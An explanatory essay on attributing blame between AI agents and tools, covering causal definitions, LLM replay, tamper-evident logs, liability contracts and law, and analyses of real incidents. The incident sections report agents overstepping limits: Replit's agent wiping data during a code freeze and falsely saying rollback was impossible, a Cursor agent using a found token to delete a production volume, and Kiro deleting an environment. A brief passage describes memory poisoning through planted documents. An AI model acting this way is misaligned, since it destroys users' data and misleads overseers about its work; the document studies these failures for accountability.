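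An agent that asks for 60 and is refused has broken its contract, but nobody loses money. The retry that paid a customer twice cost the shop 20, even though it broke no contract. A harmless breach is harder to recognise when another breach in the same run did cause harm. *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) gives an example from a model of a pacemaker. One component failed to send a signal that was due at 400 milliseconds. At 800 milliseconds, another component stimulated the upper chamber of the heart only 200 milliseconds after the last beat of the lower chamber, although it should have waited at least 850. The missing signal did not cause the early pulse, even though it came first.

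### Correcting one party's part of the log

To tell whether a broken contract caused the harm, an auditor can ask what would have happened if one component had behaved correctly. Gregor Gössler and Daniel Le Métayer's *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems* (2015) gives a method for answering this question from the logs of a single run. The auditor needs each component's log and specification, and a property that the whole system should satisfy, such as "refunds never exceed payments".

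The 2014 version for systems with timing rules works like this:

1. Cut the suspect's log just before its first breach.
2. Cut every other log at the first event that could not have happened if the suspect had behaved correctly. Gössler and Aştefănoaei call what remains the unaffected prefixes.
3. Continue the logs in every way that the specifications allow. If a remaining log already contains a breach of its own, leave it as it is.
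4. If the property holds in all of these alternative runs, the suspect's breach was a cause.

A set of suspects I is a cause if CS(I) ⊆ P, where CS(I) contains the alternative runs and P contains every run that satisfies the property. Testing several suspects together is useful when one company supplied several of the components.

In the pacemaker, sending the missing signal on time does not change the early pulse, which did not depend on it. Delaying the pulse removes the violation, so the component that sent the pulse is a cause and the other component is not. The analysis took about 13 seconds for the component that sent the pulse and just under 5 seconds for the other.

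The method assumes that the property cannot fail if every component meets its specification. Under that assumption, Gössler and Aştefănoaei prove that every violation has a cause and that every cause includes a breach. The assumption doesn't hold for the retry that paid twice, so in that case the auditor should look for a missing contract clause instead of a component to blame.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

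Astefanoaei and colleagues use a hotel booking to distinguish two kinds of cause. A travel agency asks Hotel 1 for a room. Hotel 1 records a booking and charges the customer, but replies "no". The agency then asks Hotel 2, which replies "yes" and charges the customer, but does not record the booking. The customer has paid twice and has a room only at Hotel 1, which the agency did not confirm.

For either kind of cause, the component must have broken its specification no later than the system's property failed. Let L be the complete log. The definitions then add these conditions:

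- **Necessary cause:** the property holds in every possible log that differs from L only in this component's part, with that part now meeting its specification.
- **Sufficient cause:** the property still fails in every possible log in which the other faulty components meet their specifications and everything else, including this component's part, is as in L. These logs must be long enough for the fault to have its effect.

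A "possible" log is one in which nobody receives a message that nobody sent. For the hotels, the results are:

| | Customer charged twice | Bookings don't match the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Hotel 1 | Necessary and sufficient | Sufficient |
| Hotel 2 | Not a cause | Sufficient |

If Hotel 1 had not charged the customer, there would have been one charge for one confirmed room. Recording the booking at Hotel 2 would not have changed the number of charges. For the mismatched bookings, correcting one hotel's mistake still leaves the other's, so neither breach is necessary for the harm.

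Two breaches can also both be necessary for the harm. In one of Gössler and Aştefănoaei's examples, programs take turns using a shared resource. One program stays past the end of its turn and the next arrives early, so they overlap. If either had been on time, there would have been no conflict.

The definition of a necessary cause can give the wrong answer when the log records an exchange of messages. Suppose the agent asks for 60 when 50 remains, and an auditor corrects only the agent's log. The tool's log still shows a request for 60 that the corrected agent never sent, so no possible log is consistent with both. The definition tests a claim about every consistent log. Because there are none, the claim is trivially true, and the agent counts as a necessary cause whatever the tool did. The 2014 method avoids this by cutting the tool's log before the request.

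Other researchers raised related objections to the earlier versions. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) points out that a corrected component could interact with the others only in ways the log had recorded. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) cites a case where the analysis missed some causes because it did not fully capture how one component had affected another.

### The agent asks for 60 and the tool pays 600

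Suppose a customer paid 80 for an order and has already been refunded 30. The agent asks for a refund of 60, and the tool books 600. Refunds now total 630, which is 550 more than the customer paid.

Under the original refund contract, only the agent is in breach, because an invalid call releases the tool from its obligations. The tool therefore can't count as a cause, even though refunds would have exceeded payments by only 10 if it had booked the requested 60. To hold the tool responsible, the shop needs a clause about invalid calls. The clause could require the tool to refuse them, or to book exactly the amount requested and leave the agent to enforce the limits.

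The auditor also has to decide what the tool would have done with a valid request for 50. The 2014 method assumes that the tool would have met its contract, so it always finds the agent to be a cause, even if the tool has a fault that multiplies every amount by ten. Wang, Sokolsky and colleagues (2015) show that emulating a component makes the analysis more precise than relying on its contract. Here, the auditor could send a request for 50 to a test copy of the tool.

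If the test copy books 500, the results are:

| Tool's duty after an invalid call | In breach | If the agent had asked for 50 | If the tool had done its duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent | Tool books 500, so refunds still exceed payments | Does not apply |
| Refuse it | Agent and tool | Tool books 500, so refunds still exceed payments | Tool books nothing, and the harm disappears |
| Book exactly the amount requested | Agent and tool | Tool books 500, so refunds still exceed payments | Tool books 60, and refunds exceed payments by 10 |

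If the contract does not require the tool to refuse, the only breach in the log made no difference to whether refunds exceeded payments. The tool has a serious defect, but the contract did not cover this call. If the tool must refuse, its breach is both necessary and sufficient for the excess refunds, and the agent's breach is neither. If the tool must book the requested amount, each breach is sufficient and neither is necessary.

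The audit's finding depends on the test as much as on the clause. If the tool multiplies amounts only when they exceed the remainder, it would have handled a valid request for 50 correctly, and the agent's breach would be necessary for the harm in all three rows.

### Dividing responsibility between two breaches

When two breaches are each enough to cause the harm, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, so the simple test finds no cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causality solves this by letting the auditor change other facts first. A breach is a cause if some set of these changes makes the outcome depend on that breach. Further conditions prevent the changes from creating a causal link that was not there.

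Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. If N is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on a cause, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so N = 0 and the degree is 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before one vote decides the result, so N = 5 and the degree is 1/6. The degrees need not add up to 1, since those of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6.

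In the refund incident, suppose the tool had a duty to book the requested amount. Once the auditor corrects the tool, the outcome depends on the agent, because refunds exceed payments if the agent asks for 60 but not if it asks for 50. Correcting the tool is one change, so the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the tool's is also 1/2.

The result depends on how much detail the auditor puts into the model of events. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model includes only the throws and the broken bottle, both children are causes. If it also includes which rock hit the bottle, only Suzy is a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2 because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Similarly, if two agents without permission each tell a tool to delete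 the same customer record, only the agent whose request arrived first deleted it, and the auditor can't tell which agent that was without knowing the order.

Chockler and Halpern use "blame" differently, to mean the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Contract blame depends only on whether someone broke a clause, so assigning it doesn't require estimating expected responsibility.

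There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility matches people's intuitions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the members of a group that had played a counting game. The degree of responsibility predicted these judgments better than either a simple counterfactual test or a measure of how far off each player's count was.

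It does ignore the size of the loss, however. Measured by how far refunds exceed payments, the agent's fault alone would cost 10, the tool's alone would cost 450, and the two together cost 550. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each fault adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

- Agent: (10 + 100) / 2 = 55
- Tool: (450 + 540) / 2 = 495

The shares add up to 550, which makes them more useful for dividing a bill than two degrees of 1/2. But calculating them requires the loss for every combination of faults, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fault. *Formal Liability Apportionment in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also criticises Shapley values for not being causal. It proposes a method based on causal models that needs less computation and came close to Shapley values in tests. In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and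 Mousavi (2026) intend such a rule for contracts between manufacturers and their suppliers, so that the parties agree on the calculation before anything fails.

### Replaying a language model

The counterfactuals so far corrected the agent's request directly. An auditor may also want to know why the agent made that request. Suppose a lookup tool wrongly reported a remainder of 60. The auditor could ask whether the agent would have requested a valid amount if the tool had correctly reported 50.

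In failure attribution, finding the decisive error means answering the same kind of question, and reading the log is an unreliable way to do it. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, note that the steps after a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself. A plausible but wrong argument can lead to repeated error messages and failed retries. Their method accounts for this, and with a 9-billion-parameter model it found the decisive step in 23% to 62% of runs, depending on the dataset.

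The auditor can instead give the model the same conversation with a corrected lookup result and let it continue. A language model's output is usually partly random, so one replay shows only one thing the agent might have done. The auditor needs many replays with the original result and many with the corrected one.

Suppose the agent asks for too much in 92 of 100 replays with the wrong lookup result, and in 3 of 100 with the right one. The difference is 89 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6. Apart from sampling error, at most 3 of the 92 failures would also have happened with the right result, so the lookup error was necessary for at least 89/92, or about 97%, of such failures. The replays can't show whether this particular run was one of them, because the model's random choices differ each time.

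The number of replays depends on how precise the answer has to be. If a proportion p of n independent replays fail, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the worst case, when p is 0.5, a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 96 replays, and a margin of 5 takes about 384. Rare failures need more replays. If none of n replays fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so it takes about 300 clean replays to conclude that the rate is probably below 1%. An auditor who runs the model five times each way can detect only a very large effect.

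Replays should use simulated tools so that the audit does not issue 200 real refunds. The simulation also has to answer calls that are not in the log, because an agent given a corrected lookup result may make calls that the original agent never made. If the developer has changed the prompt or the provider has withdrawn the model, the replays test a different agent from the original.

### What the log has to contain

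Each step of this analysis needs data that the auditor usually can't reconstruct afterward:

| Record | What the auditor needs it for |
|---|---|
| Contract version | Applying the clauses in force at the time |
| Arguments as sent and as received | Distinguishing a bad request from a garbled one |
| State before the call | Checking whether 60 was too much, and building the alternative runs |
| Precondition and postcondition verdicts, with the reason for any "unknown" | Listing the breaches to test |
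| Observed effect, separate from the reply | Measuring the harm |
| Identities of the agent, tool and contract author | Knowing whose behaviour to correct |
| Times and order of events | Ruling out breaches that came after the harm |
| Model version, settings and full prompt | Replaying the model |

The monitor described earlier already stores most of these, apart from the last row. Timestamps alone don't reliably give the order of events. If the agent's clock runs three seconds fast, its log might show that it sent a request at 12:00:04 that the tool received at 12:00:02. Astefanoaei and colleagues merge logs using computer scientist Leslie Lamport's rule that a message is always sent before it is received. This rule may not give the order of events between two agents that never exchange messages, but if both called the same tool, the tool's log shows which request it received first.

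*Log Design for Accountability* argues that developers should decide what to record when they design a system, because ordinary logs often leave out the information needed to settle a dispute. Recording everything is risky, though. A full prompt can contain a customer's private messages, and *Liability Issues in Software Engineering* warns that a court may reject a log if it considers the recording of personal data unfair.

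### Logs that reveal tampering

The shop keeps the agent's log and the payment company keeps the tool's, so each could edit the evidence against itself. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system for this situation, in which computers with different owners work together without fully trusting each other. Each computer, or node, keeps its own log, and others check it:

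1. Each node has a signing key tied to its identity and signs the messages it sends, so it can't later deny sending them.
2. It logs every message it sends or receives, along with its program's inputs and outputs.
3. The log in *PeerReview* is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. The fingerprint of each entry covers both the entry and the previous fingerprint: hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, entry k). Changing one entry therefore changes every fingerprint after it.
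4. The node gives others signed copies of its latest fingerprint. Without this step, it could alter an entry and then recalculate the rest of the chain.
5. Another node, called a witness, requests the log, recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the signed copies.
6. The witness runs the logged inputs through a reference copy of the program. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the node did not behave as it should have.

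Suppose the tool receives a valid request for 50 and books 500. If the payment company leaves the log alone, the replay in step 6 produces 50 and reveals the fault. If the company changes the entry to 50, the fingerprints no longer match the copy it signed, and the shop can prove that someone altered the log. If the company shows different versions of the log to different customers, its signatures on two different fingerprints for the same entry would be evidence against it.

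*PeerReview* distinguishes exposed nodes from suspected ones. A node is exposed when another node has proof that it misbehaved. It is suspected when it hasn't acknowledged a message, and it can clear itself by acknowledging it. Suspicion is much like the monitor's "unknown" verdict, since a missing reply may only be late.

Witnesses sometimes need to combine their evidence. *PeerReview*, by Haeberlen and colleagues, gives the example of a server with 10 units of storage to lend. If it promises 8 units to one client while another still holds 5, each client sees a normal reply, and only comparing the two replies exposes the fault. A refund tool that tells two agents they can each have the last 50 creates the same problem. A faulty node can also protect another by hiding the messages between them. *PeerReview* chooses witnesses with a hashing scheme to make collusion harder.

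For AI agents, the main obstacle is that correct nodes must be deterministic, always producing the same outputs from the same inputs. The harness and most tools can be deterministic, but a language model usually isn't. The harness could log each model reply as an input, so that a witness can replay everything around the model. But *PeerReview* can't check whether a node reports its outside inputs truthfully. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. A shop could likewise invent a model reply that makes its harness look innocent. The model's provider could prevent this by signing each reply.

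A tamper-evident log can't fix a contract that permits harmful behavior. If a storage network lets users contribute no space, *PeerReview* can't expose freeloaders, because they haven't broken a rule. The log also can't undo damage. Haeberlen and colleagues don't consider accountability sufficient for systems whose faults are serious and irreversible, such as a cash machine that pays out money. Refunds are similar, so the shop still has to check the amount before paying.

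The message overhead is reasonable for small groups. If the system must eventually detect every instance of misbehaviour, the number of extra messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the system to hundreds of nodes. It can grow much larger if a small chance of missing a fault is acceptable. A shop with a few agents and tools is well within the stricter limit.

### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

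Even an unaltered log may be of little use if the parties disagree about what it proves. LISE, a French research project that ran from 2008 to 2011, brought together lawyers and computer scientists to settle this in the software contract. The parties agree on which events to log, who keeps the logs, which complaints the contract covers, and who is liable for each kind of error.

The project's main example, described in *Liability Issues in Software Engineering*, is a mobile phone application for signing documents. One company provides the phone, another the application and a third the smart card that checks the user's PIN. Their agreement works like a function:

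liability(complaint, trace, session) = set of liable companies

Suppose a user complains that the document they saw was different from the one they supposedly signed. If the trace doesn't support the complaint, the set of liable parties is empty. If it does, the application's provider is liable if the application changed the document, and otherwise the phone company is. The companies can choose to make the phone company liable by default for business reasons. For instance, the phone company might accept the extra risk because it takes a large part of the revenue.

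Astefanoaei and colleagues compare an agreed table of this kind with the causal definitions in the hotel example. Under both, Hotel 1 is responsible for the double charge and both hotels are responsible for the booking errors. A table is easy to apply and can reflect what the parties want, but it covers only the errors they thought of. The causal method also handles unexpected errors, but it requires a full specification of how every component should behave. Astefanoaei and colleagues suggest using the table for known cases and causal analysis for the rest. For a refund agent, the table could cover double payments and wrong amounts.

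Causal definitions may also help a contract hold up in court. French courts prefer the "adequate" cause, an event that made the damage objectively likely. They generally reject the view that every necessary condition counts equally as a cause, and the view that the last event before the damage is the cause. Astefanoaei and colleagues consider a breach that is both necessary and sufficient a good approximation of an adequate cause.

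French law has a principle that people can't create their own evidence, which could be a problem for a company that relies on its own log. But courts increasingly allow exceptions for computer records. France's highest civil court, for example, accepted an airline's printed list as evidence that a passenger had arrived late at the boarding desk. *Liability Issues in Software Engineering* still recommends that the contract specify how the parties produce, store and protect the logs.

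*Designing Log Architectures for Legal Evidence* (Le Métayer, Mazza and Potet, 2010) gives criteria for who should keep which log. If an arrangement meets them, any conclusive result from the logs matches the one the actual events would give, as long as nobody tampers in ways the parties did not consider. For refunds, the shop and the payment company could each log both the request and the reply, and a third party could hold the signed fingerprints.

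These agreements bind only the companies that sign them. A customer who got the wrong refund can still complain to the shop, and courts are likely to strike out a clause that limits a consumer's ability to present evidence. The agreement then determines whether the payment company must reimburse the shop.

### What agent traces leave out

Agent traces are currently designed mostly for debugging. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for tracing software, records operations with their start and end times and links each one to the operation that started it. Its conventions for AI systems include fields for the model, the tool's name and an identifier for the call. Arguments and results are optional, partly because they may contain private data. Developers can add their own fields, and a shop auditing refunds would need to add the contract version, the ledger before and after the call,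 and the verdicts.

Research on failed runs uses even simpler traces. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use a definition in which each step records an action or message and the agent that produced it. Such a trace may be enough to find a bad decision, but finding a silent failure also requires a record of the observed effect.

Proposals for investigating agents have begun to include dedicated logs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and recommends an action-log schema to both system designers and regulators. It also gives a reason to keep records beyond a single run. An attacker can plant a document that an agent finds during a routine web search and stores in its long-term memory, where it may influence an unrelated task weeks later. If such a document made the agent ask for 60, the trace of the refund would contain the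 breach but not its origin. To find the origin, the auditor would also need a record of when each memory was written and where it came from.

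## What do these rules say about real agent incidents?

When an agent destroys something, the public usually learns about it from a user's post, the agent's own explanation and perhaps a company's reply. These are poor substitutes for a log, but they often show what each party had promised and what it had only assumed. Much of the argument afterward is about the difference between the two.

### A folder that may never have existed

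In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, was trying out Gemini CLI on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into "anuraag_xyz project". The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* summarizes what he reported. With details from his own write-up, the sequence was:

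1. The agent found that it could not rename the folder it was in, and tried another approach.
2. It ran `mkdir` to create the new folder one level up. The command failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. Because no such folder existed, Windows gave every file that name in turn, and each file overwrote the one before.
4. The agent could not find the files and told Gupta that it had lost his data.

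The shell tool has a written contract. Google's documentation lists what the tool returns, including error output and an exit code, and tells the caller to use these to judge whether a command succeeded. An investigator would also need to check that the same wording applied in July 2025. The precondition is almost empty, since any command will do. The postcondition requires the tool to run the command and report the result accurately, but not to make the command succeed. The blame table therefore gives different answers for different replies to `mkdir`:

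| What happened at `mkdir` | Shell tool | Was the agent careless? |
|---|---|---|
| It failed, and the tool returned the error | Met its contract | Yes, it ignored a visible error |
| It failed, and the tool reported success | In breach | Less so, though it could have looked for the folder before moving everything |
| It succeeded, and the files disappeared later | Undecided | Depends on the later commands |

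Step 3 is doubtful. Gupta acknowledged that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command and had written the analysis with help from AI. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one programmer objected that Windows does not allow several files to be moved to a single file name. Another pointed out that the overwriting should have left one file with the new name, but the output showed none. A third suspected that the agent's sandbox had blocked access to the parent folder. Gupta published what he describes as the full session, which may show what the tool returned, but only a record of the disk would show where the files went.

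The agent also told Gupta that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If that was true, it had sent his files to a place where it could not check that they had arrived. A better contract for moving files would require that the destination exists and that the agent can read it. The harness could test both conditions before the agent moved any files.

A user of Cursor, another coding agent, lost far more, about 200 gigabytes, to a single command. According to *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the agent had moved a folder to another drive and then decided by itself to delete the empty original. Nested quotation marks turned this into a command to delete the whole C: drive. Someone replying to another user's report, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, called the scenario "familiar".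 The agent is at fault if the command it sent already meant the whole drive, but the tool is at fault if it changed the meaning by adding its own layer of quotation marks. To find out which happened, an investigator would have to compare the command the agent sent with the one Windows received.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a platform on which an agent builds and runs apps, to build a web app with a database of executive contacts. He had declared a code freeze. According to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, the project's instruction file contained the rule "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven further warnings in capital letters.

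During the freeze, the agent's database queries came back empty. It then ran a database push command, which wiped the live data. When asked about recovery, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. According to Replit documentation quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes "any database changes".

| Clause | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
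| Change nothing without permission | Lemkin's instructions | Agent in breach |
| Carry out the database command received | The database's ordinary contract | Met |
| Keep development work away from live data | Nobody wrote it, but Lemkin assumed it | No clause applied |
| Tell the user the truth about recovery | Any reasonable contract with a user | Agent in breach |

The last breach could have done more damage than the first, because a user who believes that recovery is impossible may stop trying.

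The first breach did damage only because of the missing clause. Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*. In its account, SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and answers that the team had never imagined such a design. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He also promised a refund and a postmortem. The company began separating the databases and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. That mode would turn Lemkin's freeze from a prompt-only rule into a capability-bound one.

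Replit supplied the agent, the database and the connection between them, so Lemkin should complain to Replit whether the agent or the tool was at fault. Dividing fault between the two still helps Replit identify which part to repair. If the database held records when the query tool returned nothing, the tool breached its contract first and the agent was reacting to a false reply. SaaStr's explanation that the agent "panicked" doesn't help determine which breach came first.

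### PocketOS and a valid call that nobody wanted

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the database with a single request. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account:

1. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, which is meant for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
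2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API the request `volumeDelete` with the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the live data within seconds, and the backups stored with it went too.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the contract: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs. That's the contract". A mutation is a request that changes data. The precondition is a valid token with enough authority, and the postcondition is that Railway deletes the volume named in the request. Both held, so neither the agent nor the tool breached this contract.

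The dispute is about clauses that the contract did not contain:

| Assumed clause | In force that day? | Who would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| A token made for domains cannot delete storage | No, this token had access to the whole account | Railway |
| Someone at PocketOS has approved the deletion | Not as a condition of the API | Agent |
| A deletion can be undone for 48 hours | On Railway's dashboard, but not through the API | Railway |
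| Backups survive when the volume goes | No, and Crane quotes a warning to that effect from Railway's documentation | Railway |

Crane and Railway contradict each other about the tokens. Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that a token can cover an account, a workspace or a single project, and that users can limit a project token to one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane therefore appears to be wrong about environments. But these limits restrict where a token works, not which operations it can perform there. If Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, a token limited to that environment could presumably still have deleted the service's storage. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for apps that log in on a user's behalf.

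Whether the agent broke an instruction is also uncertain. Crane asked it for an explanation and published the answer as a confession. In it, the agent quotes a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent reasonably extended the rule to cover the deletion, but a monitor that enforced the rule's exact wording would have allowed the call. Crane also refers to project rules, one of which may have been broader. The confession needs checking against the log, because a model can reread the conversation and give a plausible reason for what it did that may not be the real one.

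Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Typing the volume's name, one of the suggested methods, doesn't meet this requirement because an agent that can send the request can usually look up the name. A text message to the owner's phone does, if the agent can't read messages on that phone. In contract terms, the precondition must depend on something the caller cannot make true alone.

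Railway changed the postcondition. Deletions through the API now take effect after 48 hours, as they already did on the dashboard, so a mistaken call can be undone whoever made it. The new postcondition does not apply to the April deletion. Tom's Hardware reads the company's post as admitting some culpability, though Railway comes closer to admitting that it wrote a bad contract than that it broke one.

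Railway eventually recovered the data, but PocketOS first had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. A delay on deletion, the agent asking first, or a token without authority over storage would each have prevented this. The harm therefore had at least three necessary conditions, and the agent's behavior was only one of them.

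### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. The sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The affected system lets customers look up their cloud costs.

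Amazon disputed the story. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said it affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon also told the Financial Times that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

Nobody has published the calls, so the verdict on Kiro has to remain conditional:

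| Did Kiro ask before deleting? | Verdict on Kiro | Where the mistake was |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the engineer approved | No breach | The approval |
| No, because the engineer had let it act alone | No breach, if the permission covered deletion | The permission |
| No, although its settings required it to | Agent in breach | Kiro |

The second row best fits the account of a senior AWS employee, who told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The row also fits Amazon's version. A role that permits too much is a mistake by the role's author, since the access system enforces exactly what the role allows. But the person who ran Kiro may not have been the person who set up the role, and "user error" could mean a mistake by either.

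Amazon adds that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. This is a reasonable argument that the permissions mattered, but it doesn't show that the choice of tool made no difference, because the permissions and the tool could both have been necessary for the harm. Amazon could test this by giving the original task and the same permissions to Kiro 100 times in a simulation, and to a group of engineers. If Kiro deleted the environment in 30 runs and no engineer ever did, Kiro's judgment would explain why the deletion happened, given permissions that made it possible.

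Employees also said that requiring a second person's approval was normal practice, but that the engineers had not done so. If this was only a habit, skipping it broke no rule. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS made peer review mandatory only afterward.

Even the number of incidents is disputed. The Financial Times quoted Amazon calling "both instances" user error, but Amazon later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements may be compatible if the second event stayed outside AWS, but no public log is available to confirm this.

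Replit, Railway and Amazon all responded by changing what an agent can access or what people can undo. They didn't need to decide whether the model had behaved badly to make these changes, which would also protect against a careless employee.

### What users have already agreed to

Most users have already accepted terms that determine who bears the loss. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of coding tools, including Replit, Cursor, Anthropic and Google. The terms typically give users the rights to what the system generates and leave them responsible for whether it is correct, safe and legal.

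Replit warns in its terms that generated code may be wrong and requires users to compensate it for losses their use causes. Cursor's terms require users to defend its maker against claims over unauthorized use, violations of law and the content they submit. Anthropic's consumer terms extend to "Actions", which include operating software. They put the use of Actions at the user's own risk and cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims about output, but not if they switched off or ignored the relevant safety features.

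In the LISE project's notation, the rule that many of these terms set for disputes between a user and a provider is close to

liability(complaint, trace) = {user}

whatever the trace contains. Proof that a tool reported success for a failed command would make no difference to such a formula. OpenAI's exception is more interesting for an auditor, because a log could show whether the customer had the safety features on.

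Treude criticizes the terms for treating whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent. This works when a person reviews each suggestion, but less well when an agent finds a token its user has forgotten and deletes something nobody mentioned. Some users hand over control deliberately. Fortune (2026) describes coders who let Claude Code make more decisions without asking because it saves time, although they could set it to require permission.

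The terms alone don't determine what happens after an incident. Masad promised Lemkin a refund, and Railway recovered PocketOS's data after a very public complaint. The Replit terms in the study date from August 2025, a few weeks after the deletion, so they may not be the ones Lemkin had accepted. The study covers only published terms, not the contracts that large customers negotiate, and it doesn't test whether courts would enforce the clauses.

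### Who answers for an agent in US law

An agent cannot pay damages, so "agent in breach" never fully answers a legal claim. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) set out the main ways US law could hold a person or company liable instead. They call whoever delegates a task to the agent its principal.

- **Product liability:** a maker can be liable for a faulty design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. Courts usually don't ask how careful the maker was, though for designs they may compare the available alternatives.
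- **Negligent selection:** the principal chose an agent for the task without taking reasonable care.
- **Negligent supervision:** the principal failed to take reasonable care in monitoring or controlling it.
- **Vicarious liability:** the principal answers for harm the agent did within the bounds of its job, if the principal had enough control over it.

Software has features of both a product and a service. Gabison and Xian think that agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous, which would favour basing liability on whether someone took reasonable care. They also describe an argument for strict liability, which is that users often have difficulty discovering defects in an agent and can't modify it, so the provider may be able to prevent accidents more cheaply. Providers object that they can't foresee every use. The parties could divide the risk by contract, but legislators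 and courts must first make clear who is liable when there is no contract.

PocketOS could both face and bring such claims. A rental company might accuse it of poor supervision because it left a powerful token where the agent could find it. PocketOS might argue that Railway's immediate deletion was a bad design and that its token page gave too little warning. Railway already had a safer design on its dashboard, which would help that argument. Neither claim requires anyone to have broken the API's contract.

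A blame verdict could still be useful evidence, within limits:

| Finding, if the log supports it | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI's shell tool reported success for a failed `mkdir` | The tool had a defect | Whether the defect caused the loss |
| Replit's agent changed data during the freeze | It disregarded an instruction | Whether written instructions were adequate protection |
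| Railway's API carried out an authenticated request | The API worked as Railway intended | Whether the design was reasonable |
| Kiro stayed within the engineer's permissions | It did not bypass access controls | Whether anyone should have given it those permissions |

Lemkin could cite the Replit finding in a claim about the product against the provider, whose agent ignored a plain order. A third party who had lost data could cite the same finding in a claim about supervision against Lemkin, who kept using the agent after it had disregarded earlier warnings.

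A clause that someone wrote after the incident may show that a safer arrangement was possible, but not that anyone was in breach.

### Defective components in EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives more weight to what people expect. It treats software as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. A user who reasonably expected a deletion to be reversible can therefore argue that the software was defective, even if no document promised reversibility. The blame table doesn't include such expectations until someone writes them down.

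The directive as adopted applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would not cover these four incidents. It also compensates only individuals and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not claim for its booking records even under the new rules.

Its rule on components is the closest legal counterpart to dividing fault between an agent and a tool. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective and was part of it, or connected to it, under the product maker's control. Suppose a company sells a household agent with another firm's photo storage built in, and the storage tool reports a successful backup but erases the pictures. The customer could claim against either company. A trace with a valid call and a false reply would help prove that the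 component was defective, and help the agent's maker recover from the storage firm any compensation it had paid the customer.

Railway's API probably would not count as a component of Cursor on the facts Crane gives. The agent connected to it using a token it had found, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that Cursor's maker supplied or approved the connection.

The rule that a broken precondition releases the tool from its obligations does not carry over to the law either. If the household agent sends a malformed request and the storage tool erases every picture in response, the contract rules blame only the agent. A court could still find the storage tool defective, because people are entitled to expect that a malformed request will not destroy their photographs.
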